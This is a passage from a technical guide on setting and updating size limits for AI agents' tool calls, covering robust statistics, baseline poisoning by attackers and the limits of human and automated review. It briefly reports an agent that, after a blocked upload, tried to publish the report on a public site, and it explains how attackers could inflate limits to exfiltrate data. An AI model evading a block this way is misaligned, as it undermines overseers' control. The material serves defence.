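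Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Half the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 = 1.4826. Some definitions of the MAD, including Rousseeuw and Hubert's, already include the constant, so an operator who copies a formula should check for it. Applying it twice would raise the example ceiling from 40 KB to about 170 KB.

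The limit depends heavily on whether the rule is applied to raw sizes or to their logarithms. On raw bytes, the median plus 3 × 1.4826 × MAD gives a limit of 7.3 KB in the example log, which would stop about 970 of the 10,000 ordinary messages. This limit is too low because most of the spread in raw sizes is above the median, while the MAD combines deviations on both sides. The logarithms in the example are symmetric, so the same rule applied to them gives 2 KB × e³, or 40 KB, and would stop about 13 messages.

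The table compares the two rules with p99 when the attack calls are 5 MB each. In a log with 10,000 ordinary messages, 10% contamination takes 1,111 attack calls and 30% takes 4,286.

| Rule | Ordinary calls stopped, of 10,000 | Clean log | 102 attack calls | 10% contamination | 30% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p99 | 100 | 20.5 KB | 5 MB | 5 MB | 5 MB |
| 10 × median | 107 | 20 KB | 20.3 KB | 23 KB | 35 KB |
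| Median and MAD of log sizes | 13 | 40 KB | 42 KB | 71 KB | about 870 KB |

The 102 calls that are enough to control p99 raise the MAD ceiling by about 5%. The MAD rule also avoids the masking described in the last section. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's length measurements, the value with the misplaced decimal point, which the usual test missed, lies 1,277.5 scaled MADs from the median.

### What an attacker can still gain

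Bounded bias can still be large. Martin and Zamar calculated the worst case for normally distributed data. With 10% contamination, the median shifts by 0.139 standard deviations and the scaled MAD rises by 14.5%. With 30%, the figures are 0.566 and 83.8%. They also found that, for contamination up to 35%, the scaled MAD's worst-case bias is very close to the smallest that any estimate in a broad class can achieve, so looking for a more resistant measure of spread would gain little.

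The payload rule magnifies these errors because it multiplies the MAD by 4.45 and then takes an exponential. Its ceiling reaches 5 MB, which lets the theft pass, when attack calls make up about 36% of the baseline, or some 5,600 calls. That share is well below the 50% breakdown point, but it is about 55 times as many calls as p99 requires. Doubling the ceiling takes about 1,300 attack calls under the payload rule and about 90 under p99. It takes about 5,100 under the cruder rule of ten times the median, so that rule is harder to poison than the payload rule.

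An attacker's messages don't have to be large to raise the MAD ceiling. Each one only has to be further above the median than the MAD, so in the example any message over about 5 KB has the same effect as one of 5 MB. An attacker could double the ceiling with 1,300 messages of 6 KB, and one ordinary message in seven is at least that large. Over two weeks, that would add 93 messages a day to the usual 714. Someone would probably notice them by watching the daily count, but not by looking only for unusually large messages. The same messages would slightly lower p99.

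An attacker can also lower the MAD ceiling by adding messages of exactly the median size, which make the log look less spread out. At 30% contamination, the ceiling falls from 40 KB to about 10 KB, and the gateway would stop about 5% of ordinary messages. By comparison, adding 10,000 tiny messages lowered the p99 ceiling only to 15.6 KB. An operator who worries more about disruption than theft may prefer to set a minimum value for the ceiling.

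### When most calls are the same size

Automated messages often follow a template. If 6,000 of 10,000 messages are delivery notices of exactly 900 bytes, the median is 900 bytes and the MAD is zero, because more than half the distances from the median are zero. The ceiling is then 900 bytes, and the gateway stops every larger message. The ticket agent makes exactly 70 calls in every run, so a limit based on the median and MAD would also leave no margin. The limit would be 70, and a run with one extra call would exceed it.

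A large group of identical sizes is risky even when it is less than half the log. If Δ is the largest share of calls with exactly the same value, Davies and Gather give the breakdown point of the MAD as

max(0, ½ − Δ),

where a collapse to zero counts as a breakdown too. Suppose 40% of messages are the delivery notice. An attacker who could replace another 10% of the log with copies would bring the MAD to zero. An attacker who can only add calls needs about 2,000 copies, a contamination share of 17%.

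Davies and Gather propose a modified version called MAD*. It takes the shortest distance either side of the median that covers at least (1 + Δ)/2 of the values, where Δ is now the largest share of identical values within that range. When 60% of messages are identical and at the median, the range has to cover 80% of the log, so MAD* is in effect the median distance of the other messages from the delivery notice. Its breakdown point is (1 − Δ)/2, or 20% in this case, and Davies and Gather show that no comparable measure of spread can do better. However, the constant 1.4826 no longer fits, so the operator would have to recalibrate the multiplier. A cruder fix is to set a minimum spread, for example by never letting the ceiling fall below three times the median. Some such judgement is unavoidable, because a group of 299 identical newsletters or a run of identical counts contains no information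 about how large a legitimate exception might be.

### Legitimate minorities

The earlier example of a tool that sends 9,500 notes of up to 5 KB and 500 reports of at least 200 KB is a harder case. The median and MAD depend almost entirely on the notes. Unless the notes vary very widely in size, the ceiling will be far below 200 KB and the gateway will stop every report. A rule that uses only sizes cannot distinguish 500 reports from 500 thefts of the same size.

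A statistic that can withstand 40% contamination must stay about the same whatever a 40% minority of the data contains, even when that minority is genuine work. In an astronomy example from Rousseeuw and Hubert, four giant stars in a cluster of 47 tilt a fitted line the wrong way. The giants' measurements are correct, but they belong to a different kind of star. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend investigating such points before deleting any of them.

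Splitting the log by task type or destination is still the best remedy, though small groups are easier to poison. In a group of 50 ordinary calls like those in the example log, about 28 attack calls would raise the MAD ceiling to 5 MB, while a single call would raise a p99 ceiling that far. The MAD ceiling is therefore harder to poison, but an attacker who can email the agent freely could send 28 messages in an afternoon.

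### The cost in precision

Small groups also make the MAD imprecise. Its efficiency on clean normal data is 37%, according to Martin and Zamar, so it takes about 2.7 times as many calls to estimate the spread as well as the standard deviation does. In 95% of clean 50-call logs from the example distribution, the MAD ceiling would be between roughly 14 and 110 KB. A ceiling three standard deviations above the mean of the logarithms of the sizes would be between about 21 and 77 KB. With 10,000 calls, the MAD ceiling's range narrows to 37 to 43 KB.

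Rousseeuw and Hubert describe another measure of spread, *Q*ₙ, that recovers some of this precision while keeping the 50% breakdown point. It is roughly the first quartile of the distances between all pairs of values, multiplied by 2.2219. Its efficiency on normal data is about 82%, and the 50-call range would be about 19 to 84 KB. It doesn't solve the problem of identical sizes, because the distance between two messages of the same size is zero.

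### What counts as one observation

A budget on daily totals can use the median too. If the budget is twice the median of 14 daily totals, about 4.8 MB in the example, the attacker has to inflate eight of the 14 days, instead of one, to control it.

However, an attack that was already under way when the window opened may affect every day. Suppose a thief sends 30 messages of 100 KB a day. Those 420 messages are only 4% of the calls in the log, but they add 3 MB to each of the 14 daily totals. The median total rises from 2.4 to 5.4 MB and the budget rises to 10.8 MB, which is more than enough for the theft to continue. Robust statistics work only when most of the observations are clean, so their resistance to poisoning can depend on whether the operator treats each call or each day as an observation.

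A robust ceiling also does not stop calls below it. A thief could send a 5 MB customer list in 125 messages of 40 KB each without poisoning the log. With a p99 ceiling computed from a clean log, the same theft would take 244 messages.

### Quartiles, trimming and winsorising

Other rules from the statistical literature lie between p99 and the MAD in how much contamination they can withstand.

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. John Tukey's common rule for outliers flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that this flags many regular values when the data are asymmetric. Applied to the raw sizes in the example log, the rule gives a ceiling of 8.3 KB and stops 776 of 10,000 ordinary messages. Applied to the logarithms of the sizes, it gives a ceiling of 30 KB and stops 35 messages. The rule's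 breakdown point is 25%, because an attacker who supplies more than a quarter of the log controls the 75th percentile.

Trimming removes a fixed share of the most extreme values, and winsorising replaces them with the nearest remaining value. Statisticians developed both mainly to make averages more reliable, and they help little in setting payload ceilings. If the operator removes the largest 5% of calls and takes the p99 of the rest, the result is the 94th percentile of the whole log, since 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. If the operator winsorises the largest 5%, those calls all take the p95 value, so the p99 equals the p95. Both methods therefore have the same effect as choosing a lower percentile directly, including the false stops it causes.

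The next table uses the same 5 MB attack calls. The first row shows the effect of taking logarithms without robust statistics, and the last row combines the MAD with a percentile.

| Rule | Ordinary calls stopped, of 10,000 | Clean log | 102 attack calls | 10% contamination | 30% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations of log sizes | 13 | 40 KB | 96 KB | 8.7 MB | 1.3 GB |
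| Trim top 5%, then p99 | 595 | 9.5 KB | 10.4 KB | 5 MB | 5 MB |
| Winsorise top 5%, then p99 | 500 | 10.4 KB | 11.5 KB | 5 MB | 5 MB |
| Tukey's rule on log sizes | 35 | 30 KB | 31 KB | 54 KB | about 1 TB |
| Remove calls above the MAD ceiling, then p99 | 113 | 19.6 KB | 19.7 KB | 20.4 KB | 20.5 KB |

Tukey's rule does slightly better than the MAD at 10% contamination because it starts from a lower ceiling, but it fails badly past its breakdown point. At 30% contamination, the 75th percentile is an attack call, and the rule adds 1.5 times a hugely inflated interquartile range to it on a logarithmic scale. The resulting ceiling of 1 TB is too high to be useful, so a rule like this should always have a fixed maximum as well.

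### The Hampel identifier

The last row of the table uses the MAD to clean the log before computing a percentile. This is a version of the Hampel identifier, a test for outliers named after the statistician Frank Hampel. *Contextual Information Retrieval based on Algorithmic Information Theory and Statistical Outlier Detection* (2007) gives the formula in a form that looks for unusually small values. For large values, it flags a value *X* if

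(*X* − *M*)/*S* > *g*(*N*, α),

where *M* is the median and *S* the MAD. The cutoff *g* depends on the number of values, *N*, and on α, the chance of flagging anything in a clean, normally distributed sample. It has no simple formula, so the user finds it by simulation. The usual choices of α are 1% and 5%.

*The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) compared robust identifiers of this kind with tests that work outwards from the middle of the data. Both can reach the highest possible breakdown points, but the robust identifiers did better in the worst case.

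The cutoff matters more than which test is used. For a log of 10,000 calls and α of 5%, the cutoff is about 4.6 standard deviations, or 190 KB in the example. This cutoff removes calls of 5 MB but misses the attack from the last section, in which one message of 50 MB masked 102 messages of 100 KB. A cutoff of three standard deviations, about 42 KB with those calls in the log, removes all 103 messages and brings p99 back to 19.7 KB.

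The stricter cutoff also removes about a dozen legitimate messages. Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli cite an earlier criticism that one well-known robust procedure may find "outliers everywhere", with a false-alarm rate far above the 5% or 1% its users intended. False alarms have little effect on p99 here, because losing a dozen of the largest messages lowers the ceiling by less than 1 KB. They would be more serious if the operator treated every removed call as evidence of an attack. The next section discusses what to do with removed calls.

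The last row also looks better than it should, because every attack call in the table is 5 MB. An attacker who knows the rule would send messages just below the cutoff. If they send 102 messages of 41 KB, the rule removes none of them and p99 becomes 41 KB. With 10% contamination they could raise p99 to about 70 KB, and with 30% to about 870 KB. Cleaning the log first gives a p99 ceiling when there is no attack and, at worst, a ceiling as high as the MAD rule would set. Of the rules compared here, cleaning first seems the best default for a tool with thousands of logged calls and one typical size.

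### Why the multiplier remains a choice

The figure of 13 false stops in 10,000 assumes that the logarithms of the sizes are normally distributed. The median and MAD can't show whether this is true, because they describe only the middle of the distribution. Suppose a second tool has the same 2 KB median and the same MAD, but the logarithms of its sizes follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values. The MAD ceiling is 40 KB for both tools, but it stops 13 of 10,000 ordinary calls to the first and about 230 of 10,000 to the second. The p99 is 20.5 KB for the first tool and 90 KB for the second.

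*Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) mentions an adjustment to the MAD for data that aren't normally distributed. The constant becomes 1/*Q*(0.75), where *Q*(0.75) is the 75th percentile of the assumed distribution. For a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the constant is 2.04, which would put the second tool's ceiling at about 124 KB. But the operator has to know the distribution first, and the evidence for its upper end comes from the largest calls, which an attacker can fake most easily.

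Statistics that capture more detail about the tail tolerate less contamination. *A Robust Moment System Based on Absolute Deviations and Quantile Slicing* (2026) describes a distribution's shape by dividing the sorted data into *b* equal slices and combining the median distances within them. More slices give more detail, but the breakdown point is 1/(2*b*), because an attacker only has to corrupt half of one slice. The breakdown point is 25% with two slices and 10% with five. With 50 slices it is 1%, the same as for p99, which is the middle value of the top slice (the largest 2% of calls).

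The operator has to choose how many standard deviations to allow. Rousseeuw and Hubert flag values beyond 2.5. In the example log, 2.5 gives a ceiling of 24 KB and stops 62 of 10,000 ordinary messages, 3 gives 40 KB and stops 13, and 3.5 gives 66 KB and stops about two. The accuracy of those counts depends on the assumed distribution. An operator could choose the number by deciding how much data loss the business can tolerate in one message, or by checking the ceiling against test tasks that outsiders can't influence.

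Adjusting the multiplier until only 1% of the logged calls exceed the ceiling would make the ceiling the log's p99 again, with a breakdown point of 1%.

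## What should happen to rare large calls?

Suppose the agent in the example log sends a 5 MB file to an outside address once in the two-week window. This could be the customer export that the auditors request every year, or a theft. If the operator keeps the call in the baseline, it may raise the limit enough to allow another theft, especially if the group is small. If the operator deletes the call as an outlier, the gateway will block next year's export, and if the call was a theft, nobody will find out.

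The operator can instead leave the call out of the calculation, keep it in the log and send it to a person for review. The reviewer needs to see the call's size, the tool's median, the destination, the session and the request that started the session. A message 2,500 times the median is probably a theft if it was sent to a new address in a session that began with "summarise my unread email", but probably not if it was sent to the auditors after the finance director asked for the year-end export.

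*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved an action from a prompt that showed the command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a 60-byte call with a file path can't tell that the file is 5 MB.

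### Reviewing the log before adopting a limit

A person can review the few messages that exceed a ceiling, but nobody will read 10,000. In the example log, 13 messages exceed a MAD-based ceiling. If the log also contains 102 thefts of 5 MB each, the reviewer has about 115 messages to check, and has fewer decisions to make if the software groups them by destination.

The reviewer has to decide both whether a call was legitimate and whether the agent should send that much to anyone who asks. In the earlier example of the thief who asks for long contracts, the reviewer can approve every call without letting any of them raise the ceiling.

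Ben Naim, vice president of product management at the security company ARMO, suggests that a policy automatically permit a behaviour only if it appears more than five times, in more than three separate sessions. Anything rarer goes into a report for review. He offers these numbers as a starting point for a stable agent observed for 14 days, and gives no test results for them.

The rule handles the yearly export well, because a call that appears once goes to a person. It does little against repeated attack calls, because six calls spread over four sessions are enough to pass, compared with the 102 needed to control the p99 of the example log. If every incoming email starts a new session, an attacker only has to send six emails. Counting distinct users or credentials instead of sessions would make this harder. Even then, it's safer to use the rule to rank calls for human review than to authorise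 a size automatically.

Applying the rule to payloads also requires size bands, such as "over 1 MB to an outside address", because few messages have the same number of bytes.

Ben Naim recommends that behaviour too rare to include in the policy should trigger an alert if it happens again after the limits take effect. A payload ceiling already does this, provided the rare call didn't raise the ceiling. A two-week logging window has only about a 4% chance of containing a particular yearly export, so most rare legitimate calls will first appear after the ceiling is in force.

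### How Google selects sessions for examination

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview as of September 2026, uses statistics to choose which activity to examine more closely. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, statistical and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic for outliers. In the second, a language model examines the sessions they select and explains its verdict in writing. The third can analyse individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

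Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example in which a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time. The agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly, from a different starting position each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The statistical layer selects the session for the number and repetition of its calls, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The system rates the finding critical, with a probability of 95%, and suggests limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

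A payload ceiling wouldn't catch this, because every request for 100 items is about the same size. However, the 95% is the system's own estimate for one example, and neither source gives a false-alarm rate measured on real traffic.

The analysis runs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't delay calls, but it also can't stop the call it is analysing. An application can retrieve the findings and block later calls, which could interrupt a scraper halfway through a catalogue but would be too late to prevent a theft in a single 5 MB email. The system also needs logs that contain the agent's prompts and responses, which conflicts with OpenPort's advice to keep full payloads out of the audit log.

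### Measured false alarms

An operator who sets a percentile ceiling chooses roughly how many ordinary calls it will flag, but has to measure the false alarms from a system that judges a call's content or purpose.

*AEGIS: No Tool Call Left Unchecked* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that searches the text of each call's arguments for 22 fixed patterns and can hold high-risk calls for a person to review. It is unrelated to the load-testing method of the same name. In a test on 500 harmless calls, the firewall raised six false alarms (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries that used "or" in their conditions, which resembles a known attack.

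*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a stricter audit. A language model reads the user's request and the available tools, then writes a plan listing the tools and arguments the task should need. Ordinary software checks each call against the plan. Shavit replayed logged AgentDojo runs of an older model, GPT-4o, and assumed that flagging the first malicious call would have stopped the attack. On 76 test tasks, attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the audit flagged at least one call in 40% of ordinary tasks.

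Many of the false alarms came from calls that only read the user's own data, such as a search of their email. Exempting those calls didn't make attacks more likely to succeed at the harmful step, which was nearly always a write or an outward call. Shavit then gave the remaining flagged calls to a reasoning model. The least strict version tested with this model reduced the share of ordinary tasks with a flagged call from 27.6% to 21.1% and released none of the 226 harmful calls. Each decision took about 3.6 seconds.

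The reasoning model doesn't receive the tools' output, so instructions hidden in a document can't reach it directly. But it also can't check where an argument came from, which a human reviewer would want to know. Shavit didn't test attacks designed to mislead the reasoning model. In a small live trial with a newer model, GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without the audit, so the trial couldn't measure how much the audit helps.

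*CT0* (2026) combines a fast classifier with a slower model that writes out its analysis. The fast classifier passed 22 of 236 recorded agent interactions to the slower model and handled the rest. Together they detected 103 of 125 risky interactions but also flagged 35 of 111 safe ones. According to the paper, this is suitable for requesting a review but not for interrupting a live agent. Even for requesting reviews, flagging almost a third of safe interactions would create a long queue at a busy company.

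### The reviewer's load

If an operator's agents make 50,000 calls a day and the gateway flags 0.1% of them, a person has 50 calls a day to review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold with the size of the review queue in mind. The table assumes three minutes per review.

| Share of calls flagged | Reviews a day | Reviewer time a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (false-alarm rate of Yuan and colleagues' firewall) | 600 | 30 hours |
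| 1% (ceilings at p99) | 500 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% (ceilings at p99.9) | 50 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.04% (ceilings at p99.96) | 20 | 1 hour |

The operator can also set the limit according to how much time is available for review. Someone with an hour a day can review 20 calls, or 0.04% of 50,000 daily calls. However, estimating a percentile that high with even minimal confidence takes about 7,500 logged calls per group. An operator with less data could use a robust ceiling instead and adjust its multiplier until the number of flagged calls is manageable.

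Most of the calls in the queue will be harmless. If attackers attempt one large theft a month and the ceiling catches it, but the ceiling also raises 50 false alarms a day, the theft is one call among about 1,500, and a reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.93% of the time.

An automated reviewer can shorten the queue by checking calls above the ceiling before a person sees them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a restricted environment and need no approval. A separate agent reviews the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of those, and the remaining three go to the user.

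The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of real requests and correctly denied 90.3% of invented test cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. If both figures applied to large tool calls, the 1,500 false alarms a month would fall to about 14, but the reviewing agent would miss about one theft in ten. However, the test cases involved coding, and OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent.

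OpenAI also checks its internal coding agents after they have acted. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitoring system covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and sent about 1,000 conversations to people for review, or roughly seven a day. Many came from deliberate tests. People can therefore review a small fraction of the activity, but the count doesn't include problems the system missed.

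### How well people review

Recent evidence suggests that human reviewers miss most dangerous calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

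A reviewer who caught 13.6% of thefts and saw one a month would catch one about every seven months. That difference is too large to dismiss, but the real catch rate could be higher. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and a message 2,500 times the usual size may stand out more than a dangerous command. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own product.

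Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend outside the laboratory. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which suggests that they were checking less, although the agents' code may have improved too.

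Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who were prompted about every action approved 40% of these excessive ones. Another group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They saw about 40% fewer prompts but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

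It's not clear why. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups also saw different selections of actions, so the two approval rates aren't perfectly comparable. But the result is a reason to doubt that people will automatically review a shorter queue more carefully.

People seem to scrutinise some requests more than others. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous. Reviewers may still think more about a large call if they see it next to the user's original request, since that is closer to reviewing a plan than a bare command.

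An operator can measure its reviewers by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally adding a fake theft to the queue. This would show how many of the fakes reviewers catch, and they would also see thefts more often. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose accuracy declines after a fixed number of reviews. In the simulation, sending every action to the reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending a selection, and an attacker could fill the queue with harmless actions before trying a harmful one. These results follow from the assumed decline, not from measurements of real people, but someone who can email the agent could easily flood a queue of large calls. Grouping calls by sender and destination helps, because 200 calls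 that share both then become one item.

### When to hold and when to flag

Holding a call for review prevents it from doing harm in the meantime, but also delays any useful work it would do. Yuan and colleagues' firewall pauses the whole agent and waits up to five minutes for a decision. If 50 flagged calls arrive evenly over 24 hours and the reviewer works an eight-hour day, about 33 arrive while the reviewer is away. Longer waits are common when reviewers have other work. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience.

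Holding a call for human review makes sense when the harm would be hard to undo and a delay would be tolerable. Bulk deletions usually meet both conditions, as do large messages to outside addresses, especially new ones. If nobody responds in time, the gateway should refuse the call, because otherwise an attacker could get one through by waiting until the reviewer had gone home. RATION's hold returns the decision to the agent, so it needs no one on duty, but a human reviewer can also check whether the agent has been misled.

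Flagging is usually enough for large messages to colleagues and for changes that the operator can easily reverse. Shavit's results suggest that large reads can often go ahead too, if the gateway checks whatever the agent sends afterwards. That condition isn't met when the agent serves outsiders. In Google's inventory example, the user receives the catalogue through the conversation, so reading the data is enough to leak it.

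An operator can flag large messages for review and hold only the largest. In the example log, flagging messages above 40 KB would produce about one review a day, and holding those above 100 KB would interrupt work about once a month. A thief could still send 5 MB in about 50 flagged messages before anyone looked at the first flag. To prevent this, the gateway could also hold every message over 40 KB after the fourth in a day. If large messages arrive independently, this rule would interrupt ordinary work on about one day a year.

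The gateway should also tell the agent that its call is waiting for approval. If the call just fails, the agent may try another route. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. An agent might also split a refused file into smaller messages, so the gateway should keep counting bytes against the cumulative budget.

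### Narrow exceptions that expire

Once a reviewer has approved the auditors' export, the simplest way to avoid stopping it again is to raise the ceiling to 6 MB, but the new ceiling would apply to every message the agent sends. At 714 messages a day, the agent could send about 4.3 GB daily unless a budget limited the total.

A narrow exception avoids this. It could permit one message of up to 6 MB from this agent to the auditors' address until Friday. The operator can create the exception in advance if the export has a fixed date. Ben Naim recommends time-limited exceptions for emergencies and logging every override with the evidence that justified it. If an attacker tricks the reviewer into approving a call, the exception allows only one more message to the same address, and none once it has expired.

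People who write their own exceptions tend to make them much broader. Anthropic found that almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, as of June 2026, written their own rules to permit shell commands. Many of these rules permitted any command that starts with `python`, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users. One person had given permanent permission to start another copy of the agent with its safety checks turned off.

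So it's better for the software to fill in the exception from the call under review. The reviewer would see the exact tool, destination and size, with an expiry date already set, and would have to edit the exception to permit anything broader. The gateway can also ignore very broad rules, as Claude Code does in its automatic mode. Approving one export doesn't make its size normal, so counting approved calls towards the next baseline is a separate decision.

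## How can thresholds be updated without following an attacker or cutting off the agent?

A limit that fitted the agent's work in March may block ordinary calls by June, or may have become too loose to stop a theft. The operator can recompute it from newer logs, but every update gives an attacker another chance to influence the baseline. The old limit also affects the new log, because the gateway used it to decide which calls went through. Repeated updates can therefore push a limit steadily up or down, even if each update looks reasonable.

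### Why learned limits expire

Ben Naim lists four changes that make a learned policy out of date. A new model version may call different tools or write different arguments for the same request. A new prompt template can have the same effect, and the gateway's operators may not hear about it because prompts are often kept in a separate code repository. A new or extended tool produces calls that the baseline never covered, and new permissions let the agent reach data it couldn't reach before. He recommends collecting a new baseline after any of these changes, with the trigger built into the systems that already manage them.

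Suppose a new model writes emails twice as long, raising the median in the example log from 2 to 4 KB. The old p99 ceiling of 20.5 KB would then stop about 36 ordinary messages a day instead of seven, and somebody would complain. If the new model's emails were half as long as before, the ceiling would stop only about one a day, and nobody would complain even though it would be twice the true p99.

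Traffic can also drift when nobody has changed the agent. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) cites an experiment on two sets of recordings from the same industrial testbed, made at different times. The drift between them made a detector trained on the older set useless. This kind of drift doesn't trigger a new baseline under Ben Naim's rule, so the operator also needs to update the baseline regularly.

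Before a planned change, the operator can run a few hundred fixed test requests through the old and new versions of the agent. If the new version's median message is 1.9 times as long, the operator can multiply the ceiling by 1.9 and use that until there are enough live calls to compute a new one. Outsiders can't influence the test requests. Without a step like this, every announced model upgrade starts a new observation window, which an attacker can wait for.

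### How updates can push a ceiling up

Suppose the operator sets the ceiling at 1.5 times p99 and recomputes it every two weeks from the latest two weeks of calls. In the example log the first ceiling is 30.8 KB. An attacker then sends messages just under it. If these make up more than 1% of the calls, the new p99 is the old ceiling, and the new ceiling is 1.5 times as high. After *k* updates the ceiling is

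30.8 KB × 1.5^*k*.

Ten updates multiply the ceiling by 58, to about 1.8 MB. The attacker needs about 100 messages in each window, or seven a day, and the gateway never blocks them. The ceiling passes 5 MB at the 13th update, after 26 weeks. More frequent updates speed this up. If the operator recomputed the ceiling every day from the previous 14 days, an attacker who sent 115 messages a day could push it past 5 MB in 13 days.

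The headroom causes this growth. If the operator sets the ceiling at twice p99, ten updates raise it 1,024-fold. With 5% headroom, ten updates raise it only 1.6-fold, and with no headroom it stays where it is.

The ceiling can keep rising without an attacker. An agent whose large files keep getting refused may start splitting them into pieces just under the ceiling. Once those pieces make up more than 1% of its calls, every update raises the ceiling by half.

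A ceiling set at a multiple of the median doesn't compound this way, because the median depends on how many attack calls are above it, not on their size. If attack calls make up 10% of every window, a ceiling at 15 times the median rises from 30 to 34.5 KB at the first update and then stays there.

### How updates can push a ceiling down

The opposite error occurs when the operator computes p99 only from the calls that the gateway allowed. The first ceiling stops the largest 1% of calls, so the next log doesn't contain them. The p99 of that log is at the 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 quantile of the original sizes. After ten updates the ceiling is at

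0.99^11 = 0.895,

or roughly the original 90th percentile. In the example it has fallen from 20.5 to 7 KB and stops more than 1,000 of every 10,000 ordinary messages. Each update looks harmless, because only 1% of the calls in the log are above the new ceiling. After 68 updates, the gateway would be stopping half the agent's messages.

Adding headroom stops this decline. With the ceiling set at 1.5 times the p99 of allowed calls, it falls from 30.8 KB to about 26 KB and settles there. But the headroom that keeps updates from cutting off ordinary work also lets an attacker raise the ceiling.

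The table compares five rules. In the last column, attack calls just under the current ceiling make up 10% of every window.

| Rule | First ceiling | After ten updates, no attack | After ten updates, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| p99 of allowed calls | 20.5 KB | 7 KB | 20.5 KB |
| 1.5 × p99 of allowed calls | 30.8 KB | 26 KB | 1.8 MB |
| 1.5 × p99 of attempted calls | 30.8 KB | 30.8 KB | 1.8 MB |
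| 15 × median of attempted calls | 30 KB | 30 KB | 34.5 KB |
| Median and MAD of log sizes, attempted calls | 40 KB | 40 KB | 71 KB |

Logging attempted calls as well as allowed ones removes the downward error, but it also lets refused calls raise the next ceiling. In the example, 102 refused messages of 5 MB would raise the ceiling to 7.5 MB.

The operator can avoid this by counting refused calls but ignoring their sizes. To find p99, the operator needs to know how many calls exceeded the old ceiling, but not by how much. If fewer than 1% did, p99 is the size of an allowed call, and the operator can calculate it exactly. If more than 1% did, the operator knows only that p99 is at least as high as the old ceiling, and can use the old ceiling as p99 until someone has looked at the refused calls. The 102 refused messages would then raise the ceiling to 46 KB instead of 7.5 MB.

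The same method works for calls that a reviewer approved as exceptions. The auditors' 5 MB export would count as one call above the ceiling, and its size would not affect the next limit.

Even a log of attempted calls can understate what the agent needs. An agent may shorten a report to fit a known limit before sending it, so the gateway logs only the shorter version.

### The theory of gradual poisoning

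Research on gradual poisoning mostly concerns older detectors for computer networks and industrial equipment. Comparable experiments on agents' tool-call limits don't seem to exist yet.

Kloft and Laskov analysed a web-traffic detector that keeps the average, or centre, of a window of *n* requests. It accepts any new request within a fixed radius of the centre, and each accepted request replaces an older one. They assume the attacker knows how the detector works and where its centre is at every moment. This is a cautious assumption, but an attacker who can observe similar traffic could estimate the centre quite well.

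The attacker's best strategy is to place each request at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. Each such request moves the centre by 1/*n* of the radius. If the attacker controls all the traffic, then after *i* requests the centre has moved

*D* = *i*/*n*

radii. A detector that never forgets is much harder to move, because each new request has less influence than the one before. Its centre moves at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. Moving the centre five radii takes 5*n* requests with a fixed window and at least 147*n* with unlimited memory. But a detector that never forgets also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

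Changing which old request is discarded doesn't help much. Discarding the oldest or a random one gives essentially the same result. Discarding the one most similar to the new request kept the window varied, but the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack requests. When Kloft and Laskov tried this version on real web traffic with a window of 250 requests, all 20 attacks succeeded with injected requests equal to at most 35% of the window.

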